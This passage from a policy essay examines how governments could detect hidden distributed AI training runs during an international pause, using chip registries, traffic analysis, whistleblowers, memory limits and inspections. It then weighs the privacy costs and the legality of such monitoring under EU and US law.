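But the figure of 990 is probably too high for a short list. People get onto such a list because they own AI chips or receive money for training, and many of them will move large amounts of data for lawful reasons. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the listed lines that had no node, a flag would multiply the odds by only about 20. If one in ten lines on the list had a node, about 69% of flags would be right, which is still enough to justify a visit.

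Combining two weak tests helps most with the smallest runs. In the earlier example of a two-site run, checking chip purchases narrowed the search to about 100 buyers, one of whom was conducting the run. If the traffic detector were as accurate on those buyers' lines as in the nationwide search, about 91% of its flags would be correct, compared with one in 50,000 nationwide.

### From a lead to a node

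Suppose a permissionless run like Covenant's begins during a pause. Investigators read the blockchain and find 70 numbered slots that have received rewards. They follow the tokens to exchanges, which can name 20 of the owners. The other owners have kept their tokens or sold them through exchanges that don't cooperate.

The investigators now have names but don't know where the machines are. The 20 people have 100 internet lines at homes, offices and rented racks. Half of the people have left the run or keep their machines abroad, and the other ten have one active node each, so ten of the 100 lines have a node. The investigators ask the internet providers for the flow records of all 100 lines, under whatever legal order their country requires. The detector would probably flag all ten nodes, with only about a 9% chance of flagging any innocent line. The records would also show large transfers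 to a storage company, whose logs could lead to participants the investigators couldn't identify from their wallets.

The first lead on a closed run has to come from a person or a business record. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe how a US bank's report of suspicious activity in the early 2010s led investigators to an international bribery scheme, resulting in several arrests and the seizure of more than $100 million. They suggest that banks could similarly flag unusual purchases of AI hardware and that governments could compare these with customs records, though they note that an operator could buy through shell companies.

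Once a tip leads investigators to one site, they can search the addresses it exchanged data with. Rahman advises them to inspect all the suspected sites at the same time. Newer methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo let training continue when a site drops out, so closing one site would not stop the run, and it would warn the operator to move the rest.

Each of these investigations depends on several steps and fails if any one of them fails. If the ledger, the exchange and the provider's records were each useful 70% of the time, all three would work together only 34% of the time. By contrast, three independent methods that could each find the run alone 70% of the time would all miss it only 3% of the time.

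### Verification in layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) aims for this second arrangement, proposing six largely independent layers that could in principle each verify compliance alone. Three use equipment: security features built into AI chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

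The layers have to cover hidden chips as well as declared data centres, because a violator will use whichever is less likely to be caught. Baker and colleagues treat financial audits, public information and inspections for hidden sites only as supplements, since a careful operator could evade them. They add that inspectors would struggle with training spread over many small clusters.

Baker and colleagues designed their system for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A government that built all six layers to this specification could still miss Rahman's hidden run of 10^25 FLOP, which needs 544 chips, and the run that would break the MIRI agreement's limit, which needs 32.

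### Rahman's ranking of countermeasures

Rahman considered smaller sites and rated six measures separately against private operators and states. He also rated the burden on everyone else.

| Measure | Against private operators | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
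| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Limit on memory (1,280 GB) | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement and aren't based on any trial. Each rating also uses a single word to cover runs of very different sizes. Rahman doesn't rate any measure "high" against a state, and he thinks none would defeat a determined government on its own.

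A speed cap gets a "high" rating against private operators because it would make training much more expensive. At 10 Mb/s, Rahman's run of 10^25 FLOP would need 3,082 sites and $2.8 billion of hardware, compared with 34 sites and $31 million at 100 Mb/s. But the cap would have to apply to almost everyone, because an operator with hundreds of thousands of dollars of equipment at each site can easily pay for a faster connection, and Rahman thinks there are too many broadband customers to audit.

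He objects to provider monitoring because operators could disguise the timing and routing of their traffic. He doesn't separately rate using providers' records to check people already under suspicion, who would be much more likely than other customers to be involved in a run.

#### Registering and locating chips

A registry would record each AI chip's owner and every later sale. Rahman expects it to work especially well against distributed training, which needs more chips than training in a single data centre because it wastes some of its computing.

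Location checks would show whether the chips are where their owners claim. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light,

distance ≤ speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,500 km of that server. Delays in cables and equipment make the chip seem further away than it is, so one server can identify only a broad region. Inspectors would still need an address. If many chips stopped replying, that would be a warning sign.

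A registry's usefulness depends on how many chips it misses. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI data linking about 78% of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the rest but leave around a million unaccounted for. Even a registry that covered 99.9% of chips would miss about 20,000. That is too few for Rahman's run of 10^26 FLOP, which needs about 75,000, but enough for dozens of runs of 10^25 FLOP. His "high" rating is therefore convincing for the largest runs but doubtful for the smallest.

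Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track new chips more easily than they could find existing ones, because only a few companies make the chips and their main components. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, at the start of an agreement. But that search gets harder as sites get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has large cooling equipment that satellites can see, while one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and needs only the cooling of an ordinary commercial building. The hidden sites Rahman describes are about a sixth the size of the smaller one.

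Smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025 despite existing controls, according to an estimate cited in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). In response, US lawmakers have proposed the Chip Security Act, one of three chip-security bills that Congress was considering for its annual defence bill in November 2026. The chip industry's trade association called the act's tracking rules "potentially infeasible". However, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had told him tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

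The Chip Security Act would not create the registry that a pause needs. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a version that a House committee passed in March. That version covers chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so it would not help find a run inside the United States. Rehman, who has no legal background, also reads it as letting the Commerce Department choose periodic inspections instead of electronic location checks.

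Many older chips also lack the firmware for location checks. More ambitious features would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to count their own operations securely would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to come into wide use. A pause that began soon would therefore have to rely mostly on paperwork and people rather than on chip features.

#### Insiders

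Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could set them up within a year, with asylum for people who report their own country's violations. Scher and colleagues add that people working on a secret run may fear what it could produce.

Paying informants can help too. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three people received $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' funds at Merrill Lynch, which paid $415 million to settle. In 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would offer similar rewards for reports of illegal chip exports. Rahman suggests a parallel programme for illegal training runs.

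A pause would also remove a legal obstacle to whistleblowing. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, which didn't help AI researchers worried about risks that were still legal. If large training runs became illegal, an employee who reported one would be reporting a violation. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) notes that a programme has to process tips as well as attract them, so the authorities would still need enough staff to act on reports.

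Rahman expects whistleblowing to work well because a distributed run needs people to install and maintain machines at every site. MIRI imagines tens of thousands of sites and a constant stream of technicians. Rahman's simulated runs need far fewer sites. The largest has 4,706, and the one that would break the MIRI limit has two. If each insider had a 2% chance of reporting the run, a team of 200 would almost certainly expose it, while a team of five would have only about a 10% chance of doing so.

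Baker and colleagues warn that AI systems may also reduce the number of people a project needs. They note that developers listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Gemini, but software could take over much of that work. Someone would still have to install the machines, though one person might be able to do this at two sites in a few days.

#### Inspections

Rahman values short-notice inspections because evidence from one site may expose the others, but he rates them only "medium" against both private operators and states. Rehman notes that owners who know when to expect a visit can move their equipment beforehand, which is a serious problem when a whole node fits in a few servers. Inspectors also need other sources to know where to go. Baker and colleagues therefore treat inspections as a supplement, while Rahman gives them a larger role as the step after a tip or a suspicious purchase.

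### Limiting memory as well as computing power

The MIRI agreement originally required registration only for clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. Rahman noticed that this favoured older chips. Fifty Nvidia A100s are about as fast as 16 H100s, but they have 4,000 GB of high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory built into AI chips), while the H100s have 1,280 GB. Since each node normally has to hold the whole model, the extra memory lets an unregistered site train a much larger model.

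MIRI has therefore added a second limit. A cluster would need to register if it had more computing power than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory. An unregistered cluster could then have only 16 A100s, instead of 50. Rahman estimates that the largest model an unregistered site could hold would fall from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion, and that an operator would need about five times as many sites to train an equally good model. Operators could still split a larger model between sites, but this wastes computing power.

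Rahman has given two estimates of the added cost. He wrote in MIRI's April 2026 blog post that the limit "nearly doubles" the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model. In his paper a month later, he put the increase at roughly 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP. The estimates may be for runs of different sizes, or he may have revised the first. The cost rises proportionally less than the number of sites because each site has fewer chips. The extra sites may matter more than the extra money, because they require more purchases and workers and give inspectors more places to find.

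The limit does not prevent the cheapest illegal run. Rahman's design for 10^24 FLOP uses 16 H100s at each of two sites. That gives each site exactly 1,280 GB of memory, so the design complies with both limits and still costs $1.6 million.

A faster connection also weakens the memory limit for larger runs. At 300 Mb/s, Rahman's cheapest design for 10^25 FLOP uses 23 of the same H100 sites and costs $18.6 million. The design for 100 Mb/s costs $31 million, uses chips with more memory, and would need to register under the new rule. With the 300 Mb/s design, the operator would not have to evade the memory limit but would get a worse model, equivalent to about 4.5×10^24 FLOP of well-planned training instead of 6.4×10^24.

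Rahman expects little inconvenience for lawful users. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, half the limit. But eight of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips have about 1,536 GB and more computing power than 16 H100s, so as buyers replace their equipment, even a single server will often require registration. If the memory limit proves too weak, Barnett suggests monitoring smaller clusters, while acknowledging that this would make tracking harder and more intrusive. A threshold below eight H100s would cover the owner of almost any standard AI server.

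### When the hardware is consumer-grade

Most of these alternatives depend on the difference between AI chips and ordinary computers. A registry of AI chips would not list gaming cards, and the memory limit does not cover them either, because they use a different type of memory. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics chips out of their analysis, although they expect better hardware and low-bandwidth training to make violations on them easier. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a network of thousands of consumer devices would undermine all three of their equipment-based layers.

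Consumer hardware is still poorly suited to an illegal run. Node0 used more than 1,700 consumer graphics chips but did only about a sixth of the training that would require approval under the MIRI agreement. At the average speed of a Folding@home device in 2020, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 13,000 devices a year, not counting any efficiency lost because the devices are far apart. Modern gaming cards are much faster, so fewer devices would be needed today.

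Baker and colleagues think the layers that rely on people could still work, because a network of this kind would probably involve many accomplices. Their argument is convincing for a volunteer run, because the organisers also have to recruit in public and give strangers a way to connect. A regulator can follow those traces regardless of which chips the participants use. Traffic records are also more useful here, because a node on a home line stands out more than one in an office that already moves terabytes a day.

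The argument is weaker if one operator buys many gaming cards and installs them at a few sites. A small team could run them, and the purchases might look like those of a games café or an animation studio. A government could respond by extending registration to any large collection of graphics chips. This would cover many lawful businesses, but not a household with one or two cards.

Barnett thinks controls on computing would probably become infeasible if training methods improved until a single consumer graphics chip could produce a dangerous model. The chip's owner would have no one to recruit or pay and no other nodes to exchange data with, and might be the only person who knew about the run.

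## What the monitoring would cost in privacy

In a search for hidden training runs, most of the people whose records are examined are not training anything. The nationwide traffic search imagined earlier would go through the records of 100 million internet lines to find 34 nodes. How much privacy those people lose depends on which records the authorities read. They lose the most when the authorities read traffic records, and almost none when the authorities read public dashboards and checkpoints, because the owners chose to publish them.

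### What traffic records reveal about a household

Flow records leave out the content of messages and web pages. But the addresses in them show which server someone connected to, and often which website, as Senator Ron Wyden's office (2022) explained. The record may show only the hosting company if the site shares a server with thousands of others, as many do, but it can identify a clinic or helpline that has its own server.

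Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, has spent years investigating how US agencies obtain this data. In a letter to the Director of National Intelligence, Wyden (2024) wrote that such records can identify people who contact a suicide hotline or a domestic abuse service, or who use an online clinic that prescribes abortion pills. The records can also suggest that someone has a gambling problem.

In 2016 Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell of Stanford University published a study of similar data, the phone records of 823 volunteers. From the numbers people called and the times of the calls, the researchers inferred that one volunteer had a heart-rhythm disorder and that another owned a semi-automatic rifle. They confirmed both inferences using public information.

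A detector for training does not always need the most revealing data.

| What the detector looks for | Data it needs | What the data reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually heavy uploading | Monthly total for each line | Little, and providers often have it already |
| A regular rhythm | Upload for each minute | When people are at home, asleep or away |
| Distant lines that send at the same moments | Upload for each minute, pooled from all providers | The same, for the whole country in one place |
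| Contact with other nodes | Every address the line exchanged data with | Websites, employers, medical services, sometimes friends |

The least revealing test is also the weakest, so to tell a training node from a film studio, an investigator has to use the more revealing tests further down the table.

### How US agencies buy traffic records

American agencies can already buy flow records on a large scale. The best-documented seller is Team Cymru, a US security company with a tool called Augury. Wyden (2022) quoted government contract records that describe more than 550 collection points worldwide and at least 100 billion new records a day. The contract records also list data that goes well beyond flow records, including web addresses visited and email traffic.

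The buyers included the FBI, the Army, the Secret Service, US Cyber Command and the Naval Criminal Investigative Service. A whistleblower had complained inside the Defense Department that the naval investigators were using the data without a warrant. Team Cymru told Gizmodo that news reports about its contracts were "false and misleading", but did not say which claims were wrong. Vice reported that internet providers' customers probably do not give informed consent to the deals behind such data.

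404 Media's *U.S. Nuke Agency Buys Internet Backbone Data* describes a later purchase by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which wanted to find weaknesses in US and allied systems. The tool it bought supposedly covers more than 90% of the world's internet traffic and can sometimes trace activity through virtual private networks, which people use to hide their internet addresses. Some government customers said they bought the data because getting it from the National Security Agency (NSA) would take too long.

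The NSA buys flow records too. In a letter that Wyden released in January 2024, the agency's director, Paul Nakasone, confirmed that it bought records of communications entirely within the United States. He wrote that the agency used them, for example, to protect defence companies' networks, and that it did not buy location data from phones known to be in the country. Wyden needed nearly three years to get this information released, and succeeded only after blocking the appointment of Nakasone's successor. An article in Lawfare called the agency's rules defensible and suggested that Wyden find other targets.

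During a pause, investigators who had found one node could use a tool like Augury to find the machines it communicated with without asking each provider, though they would still need the providers to identify the customers using them.

### What payments and identity checks expose

A provider eventually deletes its flow records, but the record of a payment on a public blockchain is permanent. Once somebody links a wallet to a name, the owner's employer, former partner or landlord can read the wallet's whole history and follow its future payments. This would expose people who earned tokens in a lawful training run as much as people who joined an illegal one.

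Identity checks at exchanges make that link easier for both investigators and thieves to establish. In 2025 criminals bribed support staff working for the exchange Coinbase and obtained data on about 69,000 customers, including home addresses, images of identity documents and account balances. Leaked data like this puts people with large holdings in physical danger. In January 2025 kidnappers in France seized David Balland, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ledger, and cut off one of his fingers.

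Checks on buyers of AI chips would be less intrusive. A buyer of 32 H100s is nearly always a business or a university, so the record of the sale reveals little about anyone's private life. But the record could reveal a company's plans to its competitors if the authorities failed to protect it.

### Undercover members in research communities

An investigator can follow an open training run by reading its public pages, by joining under their own name or by joining under a false one. Reading the public pages intrudes little on participants' privacy, since they know that strangers can read what they post. Joining under a false name can do lasting damage, because these projects depend on people trusting contributors they have never met.

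Most of the people under observation would also be acting lawfully. The MIRI agreement would not restrict training runs below 10^22 FLOP, a range that includes nearly all hobby projects and much academic work. An undercover investigator who wanted to join a group before it started a larger run would have to spend months among people who had broken no rule.

In 2021, the developers of Linux, an open-source operating system, banned contributions from the entire University of Minnesota after learning that researchers there had sent deliberately flawed changes to see whether reviewers would notice. They also re-examined about 190 earlier changes, most of which turned out to be sound. A training project that discovered an undercover investigator might likewise become suspicious of all newcomers, which would be hardest on people without contacts in the field. It might also move to a private group,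 where the next investigator would learn less.

Surveillance can discourage lawful activity even among people nobody is watching. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism, which were legal to read, dropped by roughly a fifth after Edward Snowden revealed the NSA's programmes in June 2013. Students and hobbyists might similarly avoid distributed training altogether, including research that would help a regulator detect it.

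Under American law, a government could place investigators in many lawful communities without a warrant. The Supreme Court held in 1966 that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, does not protect what a person tells an informant. In 1972 it held that people could not sue over Army surveillance of political groups if their only complaint was that the surveillance discouraged them from speaking.

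A regulator could limit the damage by joining openly and by requiring organisers of runs above the approval level to give it access. But it would then no longer be able to monitor anyone willing to exclude it.

### Whether European law would allow screening of every line

A 2006 EU directive required telecoms companies to keep traffic data on all their customers. They had to store the source, destination, time and duration of each communication for six months to two years, according to Agence Europe's *Most Member States want new EU legislative framework*. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the directive in April 2014 as a particularly serious interference with privacy.

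The Court has since allowed several exceptions, which *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention* (Berthélémy and Lund, 2026) summarises from a digital-rights campaigner's perspective. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court accepted that a state could order the retention of everyone's traffic data when it faced a genuine threat to national security that was present or foreseeable. For serious crime, it allowed general retention only of the IP addresses from which people connect, and only for a limited time.

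The 2020 judgment also covered a French system similar to a training detector, which required providers to run secret algorithms on everyone's traffic to look for signs of terrorism. The Court allowed this kind of automated analysis during a serious threat to national security, subject to review by a court or an independent body. It required the criteria to be specific and reliable, and a human to re-examine each match before the authorities acted on it.

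A government that believed a hidden training run could endanger its population might therefore have a legal basis for screening all lines. But it would have to show more than a breach of the pause, because the Court held in 2022 that even very serious crime does not count as a threat to national security. The detector would also have to be reliable, and one with only one correct flag in 3,000 would probably not be reliable enough.

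A second *La Quadrature du Net* judgment, in April 2024, concerned HADOPI, a French agency that warned people who shared copyrighted files. The Court let states retain users' IP addresses to fight any crime, provided that companies kept them strictly separate from other data. These records would help an investigator who already had a node's address to get the customer's name, but not to find the address in the first place.

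The next judgment could go further. In a Belgian case, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, proposed in September 2026 letting states require general retention of traffic and location data for more purposes. According to CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), companies would have to keep the categories of data in watertight separation and prevent anyone from combining them throughout the retention period. The opinion isn't binding, and the judges haven't ruled yet. Even if they adopt it, the retained data may be of limited use for detecting training, because a good detector has to combine volume, timing and destination.

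The European Commission is considering a new law on retention. Most governments told the Council of the EU that they wanted one, and some wanted it to go beyond what the Court had allowed. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), reported in July that the Commission had not published its impact assessment, which was due early in the year, and that the prospects for a proposal had become more uncertain.

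For now, then, EU law lets the authorities investigate named suspects, but they could screen every line only in a national-security emergency.

### Whether American law would allow it

The United States has no general rule requiring internet providers to keep traffic records, though many keep them for their own purposes. Under a Supreme Court doctrine, people lose most of their constitutional protection for information they give to a company. In 1976 the Court applied this doctrine to bank records, and in 1979 it applied it to the phone numbers a person dials.

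*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the doctrine. The FBI had obtained 127 days of location records for Timothy Carpenter's phone without a warrant and used them to place him near a series of robberies. The Court ruled five to four that the government needed a warrant, because such records give a detailed picture of a person's movements and people can hardly avoid creating them. The majority called its decision narrow and left the earlier rulings in place.

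Flow records show whom a person contacted, as a list of phone numbers does, but they also accumulate automatically and can reveal a great deal over several months, as location records do. Several federal appeals courts declined to extend *Carpenter* to the internet addresses that people connect from, but those cases mostly concerned identifying one user rather than examining months of a household's traffic.

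Statutes protect traffic records more than the Constitution does. To get them from a provider, investigators normally need a court order based on specific facts that make the records relevant to a criminal case. A 2015 law also bars the government from using several national-security powers for bulk collection and requires it to specify a person, account or device. So an agency can compel a provider to hand over records for a suspected line, but not for 100 million customers.

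Government agencies can avoid this limit by buying the data. The statute that stops providers from giving records to the government lets them give the same records to private companies, which can then sell them to the government. The Defense Department told Wyden in December 2023 that it knew of no law or ruling, including *Carpenter*, that required a court order for data that anyone could buy. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap, but the Senate never voted on it. An American agency could therefore screen whatever share of the country's traffic a broker sells, but it cannot order a provider to supply the rest.

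#### Section 702 after its expiry

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad through US companies without a separate court order for each person. McKinney (2026) objects in *Victory! 702 has Expired!* that this collection also routinely included Americans' emails, messages and calls.

Section 702 of FISA lapsed on 12 June 2026, but surveillance under it continues. According to the Brennan Center, a special court renewed its approval of the programme on 17 March, and that approval is valid until March 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that after that the government will generally need a separate order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

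Congress may restore the law before then. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported in November that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew it before the newly elected Congress took over. Wyden opposed renewal without major reforms, and privacy advocates have long wanted a warrant requirement. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill.

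Section 702 never allowed the government to target people inside the United States, so it could not have supported a nationwide search for nodes. It could help the government monitor a developer abroad who uses American email or cloud services. Such monitoring would become harder after March 2027, because a private company that trains a model for itself may not count as an agent of a foreign power.

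#### Financial records

Both the EU and the United States are much more willing to allow blanket collection of financial records. Their banks must verify customers, keep records for at least five years and report suspicious transactions. The American law that restricts federal access to bank records protects individuals and small partnerships, but not companies, which are the most likely buyers of AI servers.

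The authorities can sometimes demand records on a type of customer without naming anyone. In 2016 the US tax agency demanded three years of records on all of Coinbase's American customers. A judge narrowed the demand to people who had bought, sold, sent or received at least $20,000 in a year, which left about 14,000 accounts. In 2024 a federal appeals court rejected a customer's challenge to the agency's collection of his records.

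A duty to report large sales of AI chips would therefore need less legal change than a nationwide traffic search. The EU already has a similar rule for chemicals that can be made into explosives, which requires sellers to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. Such a rule collects data only on buyers of one dangerous product.

### The case for broad monitoring

Those who favour broad monitoring argue that some risks are too large to leave to ordinary policing. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have built a nuclear weapon from common materials. Punishing people afterwards would not have saved the cities they destroyed, so governments would have had to detect preparations almost everywhere. He imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and sound for machines to check.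 He thought it might be worth having the means to introduce strong surveillance quickly, though he did not recommend building the tag.

The argument can be put as a simple calculation:

expected lives saved = p × r × H

Here p is the chance that a hidden run would cause a catastrophe, H the number of deaths and r the share of the risk that monitoring removes. Suppose p is one in 1,000 and H is eight billion. In the earlier example, 18 visits to lines flagged in a nationwide search had a 0.6% chance of finding a node. If finding one node stopped the run, r would be 0.6%, and even this poor search would save 48,000 lives on average. A government that inspected every flagged line would be far more likely to find a node, but it would have to search about 100,000 innocent premises.

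Critics can accept the arithmetic and still reject the conclusion, because the value of p is a guess and a large enough H will justify almost any intrusion. The calculation also compares broad monitoring with doing nothing, when it should count only what monitoring adds to chip records, informants and inspections, which may be small. Even Rahman, whose employer wants AI development halted because it fears human extinction, advises against monitoring by internet providers.

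Broad monitoring adds most when there is no tip, no recorded purchase and no employee willing to talk. Supporters can reasonably worry most about this case, but broad monitoring might miss it too, because an operator careful enough to leave none of those traces would probably also disguise the traffic.

### Whether the system would outlive its purpose

Civil-liberties groups worry more about what such a system would become over time than about how it would operate at first. France's traffic algorithms began in 2015 as a temporary experiment against terrorism. Parliament made them permanent in 2021 and extended them on a trial basis to foreign interference in 2024. Berthélémy and Lund point out that general data retention for national security, which the Court arguably meant as an exception, has also become permanent in practice in France and Denmark.

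Officials can also restart a programme after ending it. Wyden (2026) wrote that the US immigration enforcement agency had recently resumed buying phone location data, which it had stopped doing in 2023 after an official investigation.

A training detector would have secondary uses. It would find people who upload heavily for long periods, many of them file sharers whose names copyright holders would want. It could also pick out cryptocurrency miners or people who run servers for a banned news site.

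Stored records also attract thieves and spies. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into several US telecoms companies and taken customers' call records. EDRi's *Public consultation on retention of data by service providers for criminal proceedings* makes the same objection to retention in general, and adds that most EU governments have ignored the Court's rulings and kept unlawful retention laws.

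Some surveillance programmes do end, as the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records did. The NSA collected records of most Americans' calls for almost 14 years, with little public debate until Snowden's leak. In 2014 an independent federal board reported that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States, and Congress ended the bulk collection the next year. A monitoring law for a pause could set an expiry date and require published results from the start, though the history of Section 702 shows that politicians will work hard to extend a programme they value.

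### The tension in Buterin's programme

Vitalik Buterin wants governments to be able to pause AI, but he distrusts central control. In *d/acc* he cites the "freedom tag" as an example of what fear of technology can lead to, and argues that the central authority is often the source of the danger. He hopes to keep liability rules from encouraging identity checks and surveillance.

His hardware lock fits these views fairly well. The same signatures would unlock every device, so the signatories would not need to know who owned a chip or what it was doing. He also expected people to resist extending the lock to consumer devices, because fetching new signatures every week would be a nuisance.

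Owners of chips without a lock could still combine them through distributed training. To prevent this, a government would have to watch purchases, networks or people, and it would be tempted to extend the controls to gaming cards and laptops as these became more powerful.

Buterin's solution is to keep the pause short and use the time to build defences against cyberattacks, pandemics and disinformation. This is consistent, but it means accepting that some hidden training runs would go undetected. That would be harder to accept under a stricter and longer pause, such as MIRI's.

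He does not object to all monitoring. He imagines a future epidemic in which thousands of air sensors pool their readings, and cryptography limits what anyone can learn about a particular person. The same approach might make some searches for AI training less intrusive.

### Ways to reduce the cost

#### Warrants

Investigators could be required to convince a judge before they read anyone's traffic records. In the United States a warrant requires probable cause, and a flag from a nationwide search would fall far short of that. If investigators began with a list of lines, one in ten of which had a node, 69% of flags would be right even with the more cautious detector, and that might well be enough for probable cause.

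Such a rule protects nearly everyone, but investigators could no longer discover a run from traffic alone. Their first lead would have to come from an informant, a purchase or a public call for participants. Judges could also limit how far investigators follow connections. If the first node exchanged data with 1,000 addresses and each of those with another 1,000, the second step alone could expose up to a million addresses.

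#### Short retention

Providers could delete flow records after a week. This would make detection only slightly harder while a run continues. A week contains about 476 of Covenant's rounds, enough to show a regular pattern, and the remaining records would still reveal the current nodes of a closed run with stable membership.

Investigators would lose access to older records. Because Covenant's peers came and went, a week of the storage company's logs would show perhaps a third of them. If a tip came a month after the run ended, the logs would be gone. A judge could reduce the loss by ordering a provider to preserve a suspect's records from that day on, which is already possible in the United States.

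#### Watching only large hardware holders

A government could limit its attention to people and companies with enough AI chips to matter. In the earlier estimate, about 4,900 buyers might own 32 H100s each. Checking them instead of 100 million lines would cut the number of targets about 20,000-fold, and most of the buyers would be organisations.

This misses training runs on gaming cards, which is a small loss for now. It also misses runs on chips that were never recorded, including smuggled ones. That loss is more serious, because a developer planning an illegal run has the strongest reason to keep its chips out of the records.

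#### Matching records without revealing them

Cloud companies could add up a customer's computing without showing one another their records. Suppose a customer used 4, 3 and 5 units at three companies, where a unit is 10^23 FLOP and the legal limit is 10 units. Each company splits its figure into two random parts and sends one to each of two separate servers.

| | Company's figure | Sent to server 1 | Sent to server 2 |
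|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 4 | 17 | −13 |
| Company B | 3 | −6 | 9 |
| Company C | 5 | 22 | −17 |
| Total | 12 | 33 | −21 |

The servers' totals, 33 and −21, add up to 12, which is over the limit. As long as the servers do not pool the individual parts, neither can work out what the customer did at any one company. Real systems choose the parts so that each looks completely random, and they can add a step that reveals only whether the total exceeds the limit.

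A related method, private set intersection, finds entries that appear on two lists. It could tell a regulator which of a provider's customers had contacted known training nodes. Simply replacing each internet address with a code would not be safe, because the older type of internet address has only about 4.3 billion possible values and a computer can try them all within seconds. Instead, each side adds a secret number. If h(x) is the code for address x, the regulator calculates h(x)^a and the provider raises the result to its own secret power b. They treat the provider's list in the same way but in the opposite order. Since

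(h(x)^a)^b = (h(x)^b)^a

the same address gives the same final value on both lists, while the other entries stay unreadable.

Both methods need exact matches. A developer who rents through three shell companies appears as three customers, so their totals are never added together. Nodes that exchange updates through a large storage company all contact an address that millions of innocent people also use, so a match on that address does not distinguish them. Investigators can search for connections with similar traffic timing while the records stay encrypted, but this takes far more computing, and they cannot check the surrounding records to rule out an innocent explanation.

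Cryptography also doesn't limit what a government can put on the list. In 2021 Apple announced a system of this type to find known images of child abuse in photos uploaded from iPhones. Apple's staff would have seen an account's flagged images only after about 30 matches. Security researchers objected that governments could demand that other images be added, and Apple abandoned the plan in 2022. A list of training nodes would be open to the same abuse, because the provider could not tell whether the regulator had added the address of a newspaper's server.
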